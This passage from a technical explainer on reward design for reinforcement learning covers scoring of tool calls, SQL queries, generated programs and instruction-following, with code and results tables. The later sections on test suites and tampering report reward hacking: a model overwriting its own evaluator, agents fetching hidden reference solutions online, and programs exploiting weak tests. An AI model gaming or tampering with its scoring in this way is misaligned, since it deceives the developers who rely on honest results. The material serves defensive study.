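| Switch at step 30 | 0 to 1, then 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1, then −3 to 3 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual change | −2 to 2, narrowing to −1 to 1 | −2 to 2, widening to −3 to 3 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

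Qian and colleagues conclude that gradual changes work better than abrupt ones. However, the correctness range ends up three times as wide as the format range in the gradual schedule and twelve times as wide in the abrupt one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of changing the weights gradually. With the original fixed weights, the correctness range is six times as wide throughout. Compared with these fixed weights, the gradual schedule gained 2.8 points on Llama and 0.8 on Qwen 3B, but lost 0.5 on Qwen 1.5B. A designer could reasonably start with fixed weights that favour correctness.

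Adding a bonus for longer reasoning lowered Qwen 1.5B's score to 33.2% and Qwen 3B's to 48.9%, and raised Llama's by less than a point. Liu and colleagues later used the ToolRL task to test GDPO.

### Two rewards for writing SQL

A checker can score a SQL query by running it and the reference query and comparing the results. The standard measure, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the results match. Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether a reward needs more than this comparison. Both report results on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about realistic databases.

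Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, add five components to execution:

R = 3 · execution + 2 · judge + syntax + schema + overlap + format

The syntax component rewards a query that runs. The schema component divides the number of tables and columns that appear in both the generated query and the reference query by the number that appear in either. The overlap component does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. The judge, a language model, compares the generated query with the reference only when the generated query's results are wrong.

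In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a query that returns the right result, 0.1 for one that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that fails to run. They argue that elaborate partial rewards encourage reward hacking. They also say that finer rewards made their models "lazy", collecting easy partial rewards instead of writing correct queries, but they give no figures for this.

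Word overlap shows why they might worry. Suppose the reference is `SELECT name FROM student WHERE age > 20` and the policy changes only the condition.

| Condition | Correct? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| `age > 20` | yes | 1.00 |
| `20 < age` | yes | 0.40 |
| `age < 20` | no | 0.56 |
| `age > 21` | no | 0.75 |

Both wrong conditions score higher than the correct one in the second row. The execution reward is meant to outweigh such errors, and Pourreza and colleagues say they chose weights under which no wrong query can outscore a right one. That holds if right queries automatically receive the judge's full 2 points. If they receive nothing from the judge, a right query that reaches the answer through different tables might total 5.4, with 3 for execution, 2 for syntax and format, 0.3 for schema and 0.1 for overlap. The wrong `age < 20` query could total up to 5.56 if the judge scored it very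 generously.

When every rollout in a group is right, their rewards differ only by how closely each query resembles the reference, even if the weights are correct. The policy then learns to prefer the reference's `age > 20` to the equivalent `20 < age`, which doesn't help the user.

### Why the headline scores do not settle the question

Reasoning-SQL reports 72.78% on BIRD's test set with a 14-billion-parameter model, and Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 reports 71.83% with a 32-billion-parameter model. The first score comes from a pipeline in which other models select the relevant tables and choose among candidate queries, while the second comes from one model writing one query. On the development set, Reasoning-SQL's 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.31% without the pipeline, and Arctic's model of the same size scored 70.1%.

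Arctic's model also started from a checkpoint already trained on SQL and saw more data, so that result favours the simple reward less clearly than it seems to. Yao and colleagues' experiments with 32-billion-parameter models show how much such choices matter. They kept the reward the same and raised accuracy on the development set from 64.9% to 70.5% by switching to fresh rollouts generated during training, a better starting model and a better prompt.

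They also attempted a closer comparison by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on BIRD data alone. It scored 66.49%, against 64.21% listed for Reasoning-SQL. The 64.21% seems to be a mistake, because it matches the score that Pourreza and colleagues report for an untrained model prompted with examples of the learned reasoning style. Their trained model scored 65.31%, which reduces the gap from 2.28 points to 1.18.

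The starting scores in the two papers also differ, although both groups used the same base model.

| Benchmark | Reasoning-SQL, before and after | Arctic, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD development set | 63.1% → 65.3% | 61.5% → 66.5% |
| Spider | 79.4% → 81.4% | 86.6% → 87.2% |
| Spider-DK | 71.4% → 73.0% | 73.6% → 75.1% |

On Spider, an older benchmark, Yao and colleagues report a 5.8-point lead after training, but the difference before training was 7.2 points. Scores improved more with the simple reward on BIRD, more with the composite on Spider, and equally with both on Spider-DK, a variant that requires background knowledge. These gains are only roughly comparable because the papers also differ in their prompts and in how they select tables.

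### Tests on the same model and data

Pourreza and colleagues' ablation is more informative. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with execution and format rewards, then added the other components one at a time. Accuracy on BIRD rose from 62.32% to 62.84% with syntax, 63.10% with schema, 63.75% with overlap and 64.01% with the judge. The total gain of 1.69 points is about 26 of 1,534 questions. Each of the first three additions also raised the measure it rewarded. The largest of these increases was for overlap, which rose 3.92 points while accuracy rose 0.65. Training on the judge's score without the other SQL components reached 63.75%, so most of the gain may not require the hand-written components.

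Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, tested a different kind of partial credit that compares the returned tables rather than the text of the queries. It averages three scores: the share of returned columns that belong in the answer, the share of required columns that are present, and how closely the numbers of rows agree. A correct result gets 1 however the policy wrote the query, which avoids the problem with `20 < age`.

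| Starting model | Execution only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| The same, after imitation training | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, after imitation training | 51.6% | 53.7% |

Partial credit never lowered the overall score, but the researchers used only one training seed. On the hardest questions, the 7-billion-parameter model without imitation training scored 40.6% when rewarded for execution alone and 38.5% with partial credit. The overall gains are about the same size as those in the Reasoning-SQL ablation. Together, the two sets of results suggest that partial credit helps a little with SQL, at least for models of this size.

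In their worked example, a query returns an unwanted surname column and leaves out a filter, so it returns too many rows. Its three scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.4, so the policy receives an average of 0.63 for a query that ignores part of the question.

A 2026 paper compares the Reasoning-SQL and Arctic designs directly, but without training a language model. Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, measure a reward's sensitivity to a type of error as

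|average reward with the error − average reward without it|

If the reward's sensitivity to an error is zero, training has no systematic tendency to remove that error. Estimates based on published error counts suggest that Reasoning-SQL's extra components raise sensitivity to schema errors from 0.35 to 0.48, but add only 0.02 to 0.04 for the other four error types. That would fit the small gains in the ablation, though the estimates are rough and come from systems that were not trained with reinforcement learning.

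### When partial credit is worth the risk

The evidence for partial credit is stronger in ToolRL than in the SQL experiments, and I think the models' starting accuracy explains much of the difference. ToolRL's smallest model began at 19.4% on the leaderboard and trained with four rollouts per prompt, so many groups probably had no successful rollout. The 7-billion-parameter SQL model in Pourreza's ablation already answered 58.7% of BIRD questions correctly. Yao and colleagues sampled sixteen rollouts per question, which also made at least one correct answer more likely.

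When every rollout in a group is wrong, however, even a small reward for a near miss can produce a full-sized advantage, as with format points. Under Arctic's reward, `SELECT 1` would get this advantage if it were the only query in its group that ran, although it has nothing to do with the question. This danger is limited in practice because most queries already run. Pourreza's 7-billion-parameter model had a syntax score of 93% before training, so few groups would have queries that differed only in whether they ran.

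Newer designs limit when partial credit applies. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) uses a similarity score only after the exact comparison of results fails, so a correct query isn't penalized for differing from the reference. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 0.2 to a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and by default makes credit for finding the right tables and columns depend on execution.

*DualSQL* (2026) separates selecting the relevant tables and columns from writing the query. Selection can receive partial credit, but a wrong query receives none. A selection that contains everything needed plus some extras can score 0.9, with no further deduction until fewer than a fifth of the selected items are relevant. That tolerance makes sense if a missing column is worse than a surplus one, but it also lets the policy select five times as many items as it needs.

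### Coding the comparison

The following code scores tool calls using ToolRL's formulas, with two changes. A call to the wrong tool gets no credit for its arguments, and each extra call adds 1 to the denominator.

```python
import json
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def parse_calls(text):
    """Read one JSON call per line. Return None if any is unreadable."""
    try:
        calls = [json.loads(s) for s in text.splitlines() if s.strip()]
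        pairs = [(c["name"], c["parameters"]) for c in calls]
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError, RecursionError):
        return None
    valid = all(isinstance(n, str) and isinstance(a, dict) for n, a in pairs)
    return pairs if valid else None

def share(a, b):
    a, b = set(a), set(b)
    return len(a & b) / len(a | b) if a | b else 1.0

def same(a, b):                       # in Python, True == 1
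    return isinstance(a, bool) == isinstance(b, bool) and a == b

def pair_score(ref, pred):
    if ref[0] != pred[0]:
        return 0.0
    values = sum(k in pred[1] and same(v, pred[1][k])
                 for k, v in ref[1].items())
    return share(ref[1], pred[1]) + values

def correctness(ref, pred):
    if pred is None:
        return -3.0
    total = share([n for n, _ in ref], [n for n, _ in pred])
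    if ref and pred:
        table = [[pair_score(r, p) for p in pred] for r in ref]
        rows, cols = linear_sum_assignment(table, maximize=True)
        total += sum(table[i][j] for i, j in zip(rows, cols))
    surplus = max(len(pred) - len(ref), 0)
    top = 1 + sum(1 + len(args) for _, args in ref) + surplus
    return 6 * total / top - 3
```

The weather example still scores 1.71, but repeating one of its calls now lowers the score to 1.13. The assignment routine finds the best pairing without trying every permutation, which would be impractical if a policy wrote fifty calls in one response.

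Parsing has to come before any comparison. A scoring function in the blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) likewise checks that the output has parsed before it compares fields such as date and province. In the tool-call reward, an unreadable call scores −3, the same as a completely wrong one. An empty list is different, because making no call is sometimes right.

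Python ignores the order of arguments when it compares dictionaries, but not the order of items in lists inside them. If the order of a list doesn't matter to the tool, as with a list of guests, the code should sort the list before comparing. The code also treats `2` and `"2"` as different. Whether that is a false negative depends on the tool, so it is safest to convert a value only where the tool would. If `weather` uses Celsius by default and the reference call has only a city, a correct call that adds `units="celsius"` scores 2 instead of 3. Filling in the defaults in both calls before comparing them fixes this.

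The usual execution match for SQL ignores duplicate rows because, as *DualSQL* explains, it converts the query results to sets before comparing them. A query that lists Ann twice therefore matches a reference that lists her once. The code below counts duplicates and checks row order only when the question specifies an order.

```python
import sqlite3
from collections import Counter
from time import monotonic

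def run(query, path, seconds=5):
    db = sqlite3.connect(f"file:{path}?mode=ro", uri=True)   # read-only
    stop = monotonic() + seconds
    db.set_progress_handler(lambda: monotonic() > stop, 10_000)
    try:
        return db.execute(query).fetchall()
    except (sqlite3.Error, sqlite3.Warning, ValueError):
        return None
    finally:
        db.close()

def matches(query, reference, paths, ordered=False):
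    for path in paths:
        got, want = run(query, path), run(reference, path)
        if want is None:
            raise ValueError("the reference query failed")
        if got is None:
            return False
        if not ordered:
            got, want = Counter(got), Counter(want)
        if got != want:
            return False
    return True
```

The function accepts several databases because a wrong query can return the right rows by accident. The condition `age > 21` selects the same students as `age > 20` if nobody in the database is 21. A second database with the same tables but different rows, including a 21-year-old, exposes the error.

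Empty results are the easiest to match by accident, since any query with an impossible condition returns nothing. Yao and colleagues found that many reference queries in BIRD's training data returned nothing. They removed these and the queries that took more than five seconds, about 1,400 of the 9,428 examples in total. A developer who keeps questions with empty results should at least add database rows that make the reference query return something.

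Extra data won't reveal a query that is always correct but needlessly slow, such as one that joins an irrelevant table. In a simulation by Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues, 20% of queries at the start of training had a join error that never changed the output. After 2,000 steps of training with execution as the only reward, 20% still had it, while errors that usually changed the output had fallen from 30% to 0.4%. Adding a component that detected join errors reduced them even when the detector was often wrong. Such a component makes sense if speed matters, but its false alarms will lower the reward for some good queries.

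## Scoring generated programs with tests

A SQL checker can compare a query's result with that of a reference query. A program in a language such as Python usually has to work on inputs that nobody has listed, so the checker runs it on a sample of inputs and compares each output with a known answer. An input and its known answer form a test, and a collection of tests is a test suite. The quality of the reward depends on which tests are chosen and on the system that runs the program.

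### Running code that nobody has read

A generated program may loop forever, fill the memory or delete files, usually by accident. The checker therefore runs it in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the system, and limits its time, memory and output. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, each with its own tasks, tools and scoring code. They assumed that the model could change almost anything inside the sandbox, so they kept the reference answers on a separate server and added the hidden tests to the sandbox only when scoring began.

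Hidden tests are tests that the policy can't see while it works. If it can see them, it can write special cases for them. For example, a function that should sort any list could return stored answers for the three lists in the test suite. Developers can easily leak hidden tests by accident. Zarov and colleagues found 60 environments that showed the policy some form of the reference, most often in feedback text. One listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. The repaired environments report only correctness, scores and counts.

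If a program reads an input and prints an answer, the expected answers can stay outside the sandbox. In the following code, `sandbox` stands for the developer's isolated service, and each call to it starts a fresh copy.

```python
LIMITS = dict(seconds=5, memory_mb=512, output_kb=100, network=False)

class SandboxError(Exception):
    """The sandbox failed, rather than the program inside it."""

def run_test(sandbox, program, reference, test):
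    for _ in range(3):
        try:
            result = sandbox.run(program, test["input"], **LIMITS)
            break
        except SandboxError:
            continue
    else:                                  # three failures in a row
        try:
            sandbox.run(reference, test["input"], **LIMITS)
            return "crash"                 # only this program breaks it
        except SandboxError:
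            return "lost"
    if result.hit_limit:
        return "limit"
    if result.exit_code != 0:
        return "crash"
    same = result.output.split() == test["output"].split()
    return "pass" if same else "wrong"

def components(outcomes, tokens, target=4000):
    if "lost" in outcomes:
        return None                        # drop this rollout
    passed = outcomes.count("pass") / len(outcomes)
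    return {
        "pass": passed,
        "length": float(passed == 1 and tokens <= target),
        "clean": float("crash" not in outcomes and "limit" not in outcomes),
    }
```

### Failed programs and failed machines

A program fails a test if it gives a wrong answer, crashes or exceeds a limit. A lost run is different because the machine failed, and the program may be correct. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct but a server fault gives one of them a reward of 0, that rollout's advantage is −2.65, and the update makes the policy less likely to write that correct program.

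Zarov and colleagues warn that these false zeros are worse than random noise because they correlate with the policy's behaviour. For example, a program that runs for longer is more likely to hit a server fault, so the policy could learn to avoid slow but correct solutions. They recommend retrying or dropping lost runs. A developer who drops a run has to remove the whole rollout before summing the components, because a sum that skips missing scores comes to 0 when every score is missing.

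If lost runs are dropped, a policy that learned to break the sandbox could avoid bad scores altogether. Zarov and colleagues rejected one design because a policy could have turned every grade into an error. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests how often agents exploit flaws in scoring, counts every timeout and crash as a failure. As a compromise, the code above runs the reference solution after three sandbox failures. If that solution works, the code attributes the failures to the policy's program.

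### All the tests or a share of them

The simplest reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The alternative is partial credit, where the reward is the share of tests passed. Partial credit can rank programs when none is fully right, but it also rewards programs that are only nearly right.

| Tests passed | Share | Advantage | All or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
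| 10 | 1.0 | +0.74 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 0.0 | −1.72 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the reward is the share of tests passed, the update reinforces the two programs that fail a test, and their combined reinforcement is greater than the correct program's. This is reasonable early in training, when passing nine tests out of ten is progress, but less so if the failed test is the only one that checks an edge case, such as an empty list.

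The share of tests passed also depends on the mix of tests. If eight of ten tests expect the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 0.8. Zarov and colleagues fixed problems of this kind in 16 environments. In one, the policy had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed an error for every input got 75% of the best legitimate score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that value.

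For tests with yes-or-no answers, they recommend scoring with Youden's J:

J = share of "yes" tests passed + share of "no" tests passed − 1

The program that always prints "no" gets J = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A program that passes both "yes" tests and six of the eight "no" tests also passes 80% of the tests overall, but its J is 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75. When answers are not yes or no, a developer can use the score (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the share of tests the program passes and b is the share the best trivial program passes. With either score, running an empty program and a few constant answers before training is a useful check, since all of them should get about 0.

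### A three-part reward for programming

The experiments by Liu and colleagues include a programming task with three components, which the function `components` above reproduces:

- pass: the share of tests passed
- length: 1 if the response has at most 4,000 tokens and passes every test, otherwise 0
- clean: 1 if the program compiles and runs without errors, otherwise 0

The code treats an exceeded limit as an error. With equal weights and ten tests, the sums are as follows.

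| Response | Pass | Length | Clean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fails one test, 3,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes nine tests, crashes on the tenth | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clean component, unlike the length component, has no gate, so a program that prints nothing scores higher than one that passes nine tests and crashes on the last. A policy could also earn the clean point by writing programs that catch every error and continue, which hides faults without fixing them.

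The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems, with and without the clean component. The table shows the effect of adding it under GRPO on four sets of competition-style problems.

| Benchmark | Tests passed | Responses over 4,000 tokens | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% → 68.1% | 5.2% → 11.2% | 25.0% → 20.3% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% → 65.6% | 14.2% → 19.3% | 14.1% → 3.9% |
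| Codeforces | 68.1% → 69.5% | 18.1% → 16.9% | 7.0% → 2.5% |
| Taco | 45.1% → 44.4% | 11.8% → 14.7% | 37.7% → 30.0% |

The component directly rewards programs without errors, and errors fell on every benchmark. Correctness improved much less. On CodeContests, the share of programs with errors fell by 10.2 percentage points but the pass rate rose by only 2.4, so many programs that no longer crashed probably still gave wrong answers. The pass component had already discouraged crashes, because a program that crashes fails the test. Training on the first two components alone had cut the error rate on CodeContests from 29.7% to 14.1%.

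Over-long responses became more common on three of the four benchmarks, perhaps because the policy optimized less for length once it was one of three reward components instead of one of two.

Under GDPO, the researchers' own way of combining components, errors on CodeContests fell even further, from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the pass rate fell on all four benchmarks, with the average dropping from 63.4% to 62.0%. Under GRPO, the average had risen from 60.9% to 61.9%. With one figure per setting, neither change is strong evidence. A developer who mainly wants correct programs has little reason to add the third component, but one whose users are badly affected by crashes might accept a lower pass rate.

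### Suites that accept wrong programs

Test suites often accept incorrect programs because a small suite leaves many inputs unchecked, whereas rules that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, 80-fold. The added tests reduced the measured success of models by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%.

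Tests for larger software have the same weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix a reported fault in real software. Rajan asked a language model to write patches (changes to the code) that pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch and the reference fix to see whether they behaved differently.

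| Attacker | Saw part of the reference fix | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Different on a case in the fault report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs. The last column is the safer guide to wrong patches, because a valid fix can differ from the reference on some obscure input. The last row is closest to training, where the policy has no access to the reference, but it gets many more attempts than this attacker did.

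Comparing the patches with the reference also corrected the first version of the audit, from which Gupta and Joshi quote a rate of 28.5%. Three of the 14 tasks behind that rate accepted only the correct fix, which the attacker had reproduced while trying to write a wrong one.

On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks built from real software projects, the tests for 2 to 4 of the 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong patch. Wrong patches also passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 in a single round of attacks, even though engineers had spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark before its release in 2026.

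These rates come from an attacker trying to cheat, so they measure what the tests permit rather than what ordinary training rewards. Rajan also checked successful solutions that developers had used as training examples. Of 873 from one public dataset, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the fault report. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and two reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. One wrong fix skipped the exact item that the test checked. In a second dataset, from R2E-Gym, the reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong.

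Some test suites reject correct programs, often because they check for details that aren't in the task description. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this fault in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

### When a model writes the tests

A language model can write more tests for a thin suite, but they need checking too. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject the wrong patches, then ran each test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected the reference fix. Typical causes were a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. Adding such a test to the reward would have given correct programs a score of 0.

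A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. It classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Across all runs, execution could check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, and 31 of them were correct.

The solution is to accept a new test only if the reference passes it and the known wrong program fails it. With this rule, a later version of the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

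### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether rewarding wrong programs damages a policy. The experiment used MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 further tests per problem. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests and five used the extra tests, with everything else the same.

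The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained with the extra tests. When Zhang scored both groups on held-out problems using the extra tests, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The extra reward was therefore almost entirely measurement error.

Zhang classified all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that the program was truly wrong in 47.6% of them. In the rest, the fault lay elsewhere, for example in an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the task didn't allow. This doesn't explain why rewarding the truly wrong programs did so little harm.

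The share of false positives did not grow during training, nor in 800-step runs with two other small models. Part of the reason is that the wrong programs that passed the tests gave the policy nothing general to learn. They contained ordinary mistakes that the untrained model already made, and the mistakes differed from problem to problem. On the largest persistent source of false rewards, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were distinct. Also, when right and wrong programs in the same group pass, they receive the same reward, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones. Among groups with at least one passing program, the update favoured wrong programs only in the 11.9% where every passing program was a false positive.

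A weak test does much more harm when one trick works on many problems, because each success makes the model more likely to use the trick on the others. The constant answer in the WebAssembly environment was such a trick. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, a small model that could overwrite the code that evaluated it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

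Zhang's result has limits. Training improved accuracy on held-out MBPP problems by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little gain for a leak to reduce, and a gap of 0.75 points would have been a substantial part of it. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable policy or a longer run might find shortcuts that these models couldn't.

The study also describes a way to find leaky test suites before training that takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The ranking of problems by this measure correlated at 0.80 with their ranking by false rewards during training. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

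### Measures that don't run the program

Static measures score a program's text without running it. A linter, for example, flags unused variables and suspicious constructions, and a complexity measure may count the branches in a function. Either could be a component of the reward, but bad code can easily score well on both. An empty function has almost no complexity and may produce no warnings, so such a component should have a gate like the one on length.

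Static checks are more useful for requirements that tests cannot observe. In the earlier SQL simulation, a detector for needless joins made them less common, even though they never changed the output. Zarov and colleagues used static checks to enforce rules about how programs are built. Some of their tasks require the policy to write a system from scratch in a given language, such as a database server in Rust. One submission was a short Rust program that started a Python server. Its outputs were correct, so no ordinary test would have rejected it. The team now inspects the source code and the build for calls to other programs and for outside libraries. These checks can also reject legitimate programs, so developers have to watch for false positives.

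### Tampering with the scorer

An agent that can edit files and run commands may interfere with the scoring. It might change the tests, the scoring code or the recorded result, or find the answer somewhere it was not meant to look. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes tampering as exploiting the environment, as distinct from exploiting a weakness in what the reward measures.

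Restricting access helps a great deal. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be done honestly but offered shortcuts, including chances to tamper. Simple protections, such as removing the scorer's own files from the agent's workspace, reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't show how well these protections work during training that rewards every successful exploit. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), current agents cheat in 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) of runs.

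Zarov and colleagues had to keep fixing environments that a policy could exploit during training, and merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run. When they blocked one exploit, the policy often switched to another. After they removed the reference solution from the project's version history in one set of tasks, the agents fetched it from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

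The researchers couldn't always cut off the network entirely because some tasks need to download software, so they allowed only the connections each task requires and enforced the rule from outside the sandbox. Every one to three days, they examined the training logs, looking at the highest-scoring sessions in each environment and at any exact score that many sessions shared. They first found many of the flaws this way rather than by reviewing the code.

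## Scoring prose with countable properties

Essays and emails have no test suite, so a checker for prose has to count things in the text, such as words, paragraphs, required keywords, or phrases shared with a reference text. A useless text can still score well on all of these.

### Checking instructions in code

People often attach countable requirements to a request, such as a word limit or a term the response must include. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models meet such requirements. A short Python function can check each of its 25 constraint templates. The following functions count keywords and paragraphs.

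```python
import re

def keyword_count(text, keyword):
    pattern = rf"(?<!\w){re.escape(keyword)}(?!\w)"
    return len(re.findall(pattern, text, flags=re.IGNORECASE))

def paragraph_count(text):
    return sum(bool(p.strip()) for p in re.split(r"\n\s*\n", text))
```

If the keyword is "plan", the first function rightly ignores "planet", but it also ignores "plans", which many users would accept. It finds the word in bold (`**plan**`) but not in italics (`_plan_`), because Python treats the underscore as part of a word. The second function counts a heading as a paragraph, and it counts each list item as one too if blank lines separate the items. For word limits, splitting the text at spaces counts a free-standing dash as a word and "state-of-the-art" as only one.

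IFEval allows for some of these false negatives by reporting both strict and loose accuracy. Loose accuracy also counts a response as correct if it passes without its first or last line or without some font markers, so an opening line such as "Here is your summary" doesn't break a rule about the first word. Both are reported at two levels. A response that meets two of three constraints fails at the prompt level, which requires all of them, but gets credit for two at the instruction level.

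False positives are harder to fix. For example, an empty response satisfies every upper limit and avoids every banned word. To handle such cases, the evaluation in *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on Arabic-centric models, gives a score of zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets.

### Training on the checks

Reinforcement learning could help with such constraints, because models can often meet them but don't do so reliably. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models' success on IFEval rose by more than 20% when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one.

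*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the term RLVR, describes an early attempt. The developers combined ordinary requests with IFEval's constraints to make 14,973 prompts, and mixed these with a similar number of mathematics problems. A response earned 10 points if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter model improved only slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval and from 23.9% to 24.3% on a new set of constraints. The developers dropped the constraint prompts for the 405-billion-parameter model, the largest, because those prompts had not helped much in early runs.

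Some runs also produced meaningless text when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. Even with a penalty ten times as strong, the model sometimes met a constraint without properly answering the request. When asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, it wrote only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". The paper presents this as a response without over-optimisation.

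Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, got much larger gains from more varied training. They wrote 29 new training constraints, added IFEval's 25 with wider ranges of values, and attached up to five or six constraints to a prompt. They used a table of conflicts to avoid combining contradictory constraints. Each satisfied constraint added its weight to the reward, and GRPO compared 16 rollouts per prompt. To test transfer, they built IFBench, which has 58 further constraints and 300 prompts.

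| Measure | Before training | Checkers only | Checkers and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% | 30.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5% | 21.3% | 31.6% |

Training started from a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The policy gained 19.1 points on IFBench, which shows that it learned more than the training constraints. Accuracy improved most on rules about individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, rising from 7.0% to 48.1%. However, not all the test constraints are new. Both lists include a rule about placing a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and the training list has a rule requiring one palindrome where the test list has one requiring ten.

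AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The fall from 33.5% to 21.3% is a large loss of general quality, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 1.1 points. In one example of this loss, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model answered with the required keywords in bold, over and over. Repetition helps with all four constraints, and none of them requires the model to answer the pricing question.

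### Is the loss of quality avoidable?

Some loss of quality is inevitable. If every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible summary will be poor. A judge that sees only the original request, without the constraint, will penalize the summary for this, although the user asked for the constraint.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that much of the loss is avoidable. They trained models in five configurations with the checkers as the only reward. The average share of IFBench prompts satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, the rating fell by 1.26 points. The constraint did not force the loss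 in those cases, because the untrained model had met it with a better answer.

The researchers found a similar pattern in released models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given one request alone, it wrote a full explanation that three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00 but received full credit from the checker.

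### Adding a measure of quality

Pyatkin's remedy was to add a reward model. If V is the reward from the checkers and the response satisfies at least one constraint, the total is

- V + 1, if the judge's score is above a threshold
- V − 0.5, otherwise

If each constraint is worth 1 point, a good response that meets one constraint scores 2, while a poor response scores 1.5 if it meets two and 2.5 if it meets three. The judge's score can therefore outweigh a difference of one constraint but not two.

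This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, as the last column of the table shows. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the new constraint scores as slightly lower, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The run with the judge also had fewer rollouts per prompt and probably fewer steps, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. The Tülu 3 developers had advised against adding reward-model scores to a checker, but they had tested the combination on GSM8K, where correctness is most of what matters.

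Yoon and colleagues propose a method without a judge, called CALIF. It uses the frozen copy of the starting model that many training programs already keep, and computes how probable that copy finds a response to the request without its constraints. A string of keywords is a very improbable reply to a question about flowers. The steps are:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them.
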